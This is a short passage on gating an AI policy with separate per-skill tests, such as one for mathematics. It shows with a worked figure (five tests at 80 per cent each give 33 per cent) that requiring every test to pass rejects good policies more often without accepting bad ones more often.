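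A developer can protect particular skills, such as mathematics, by requiring the policy to pass a separate test for each important one, perhaps allowing a small loss on each. Requiring the policy to pass every test raises the chance of rejecting a good policy, though not of accepting a bad one. If a good policy has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of five independent tests, it passes all five only 33 per cent of the time.
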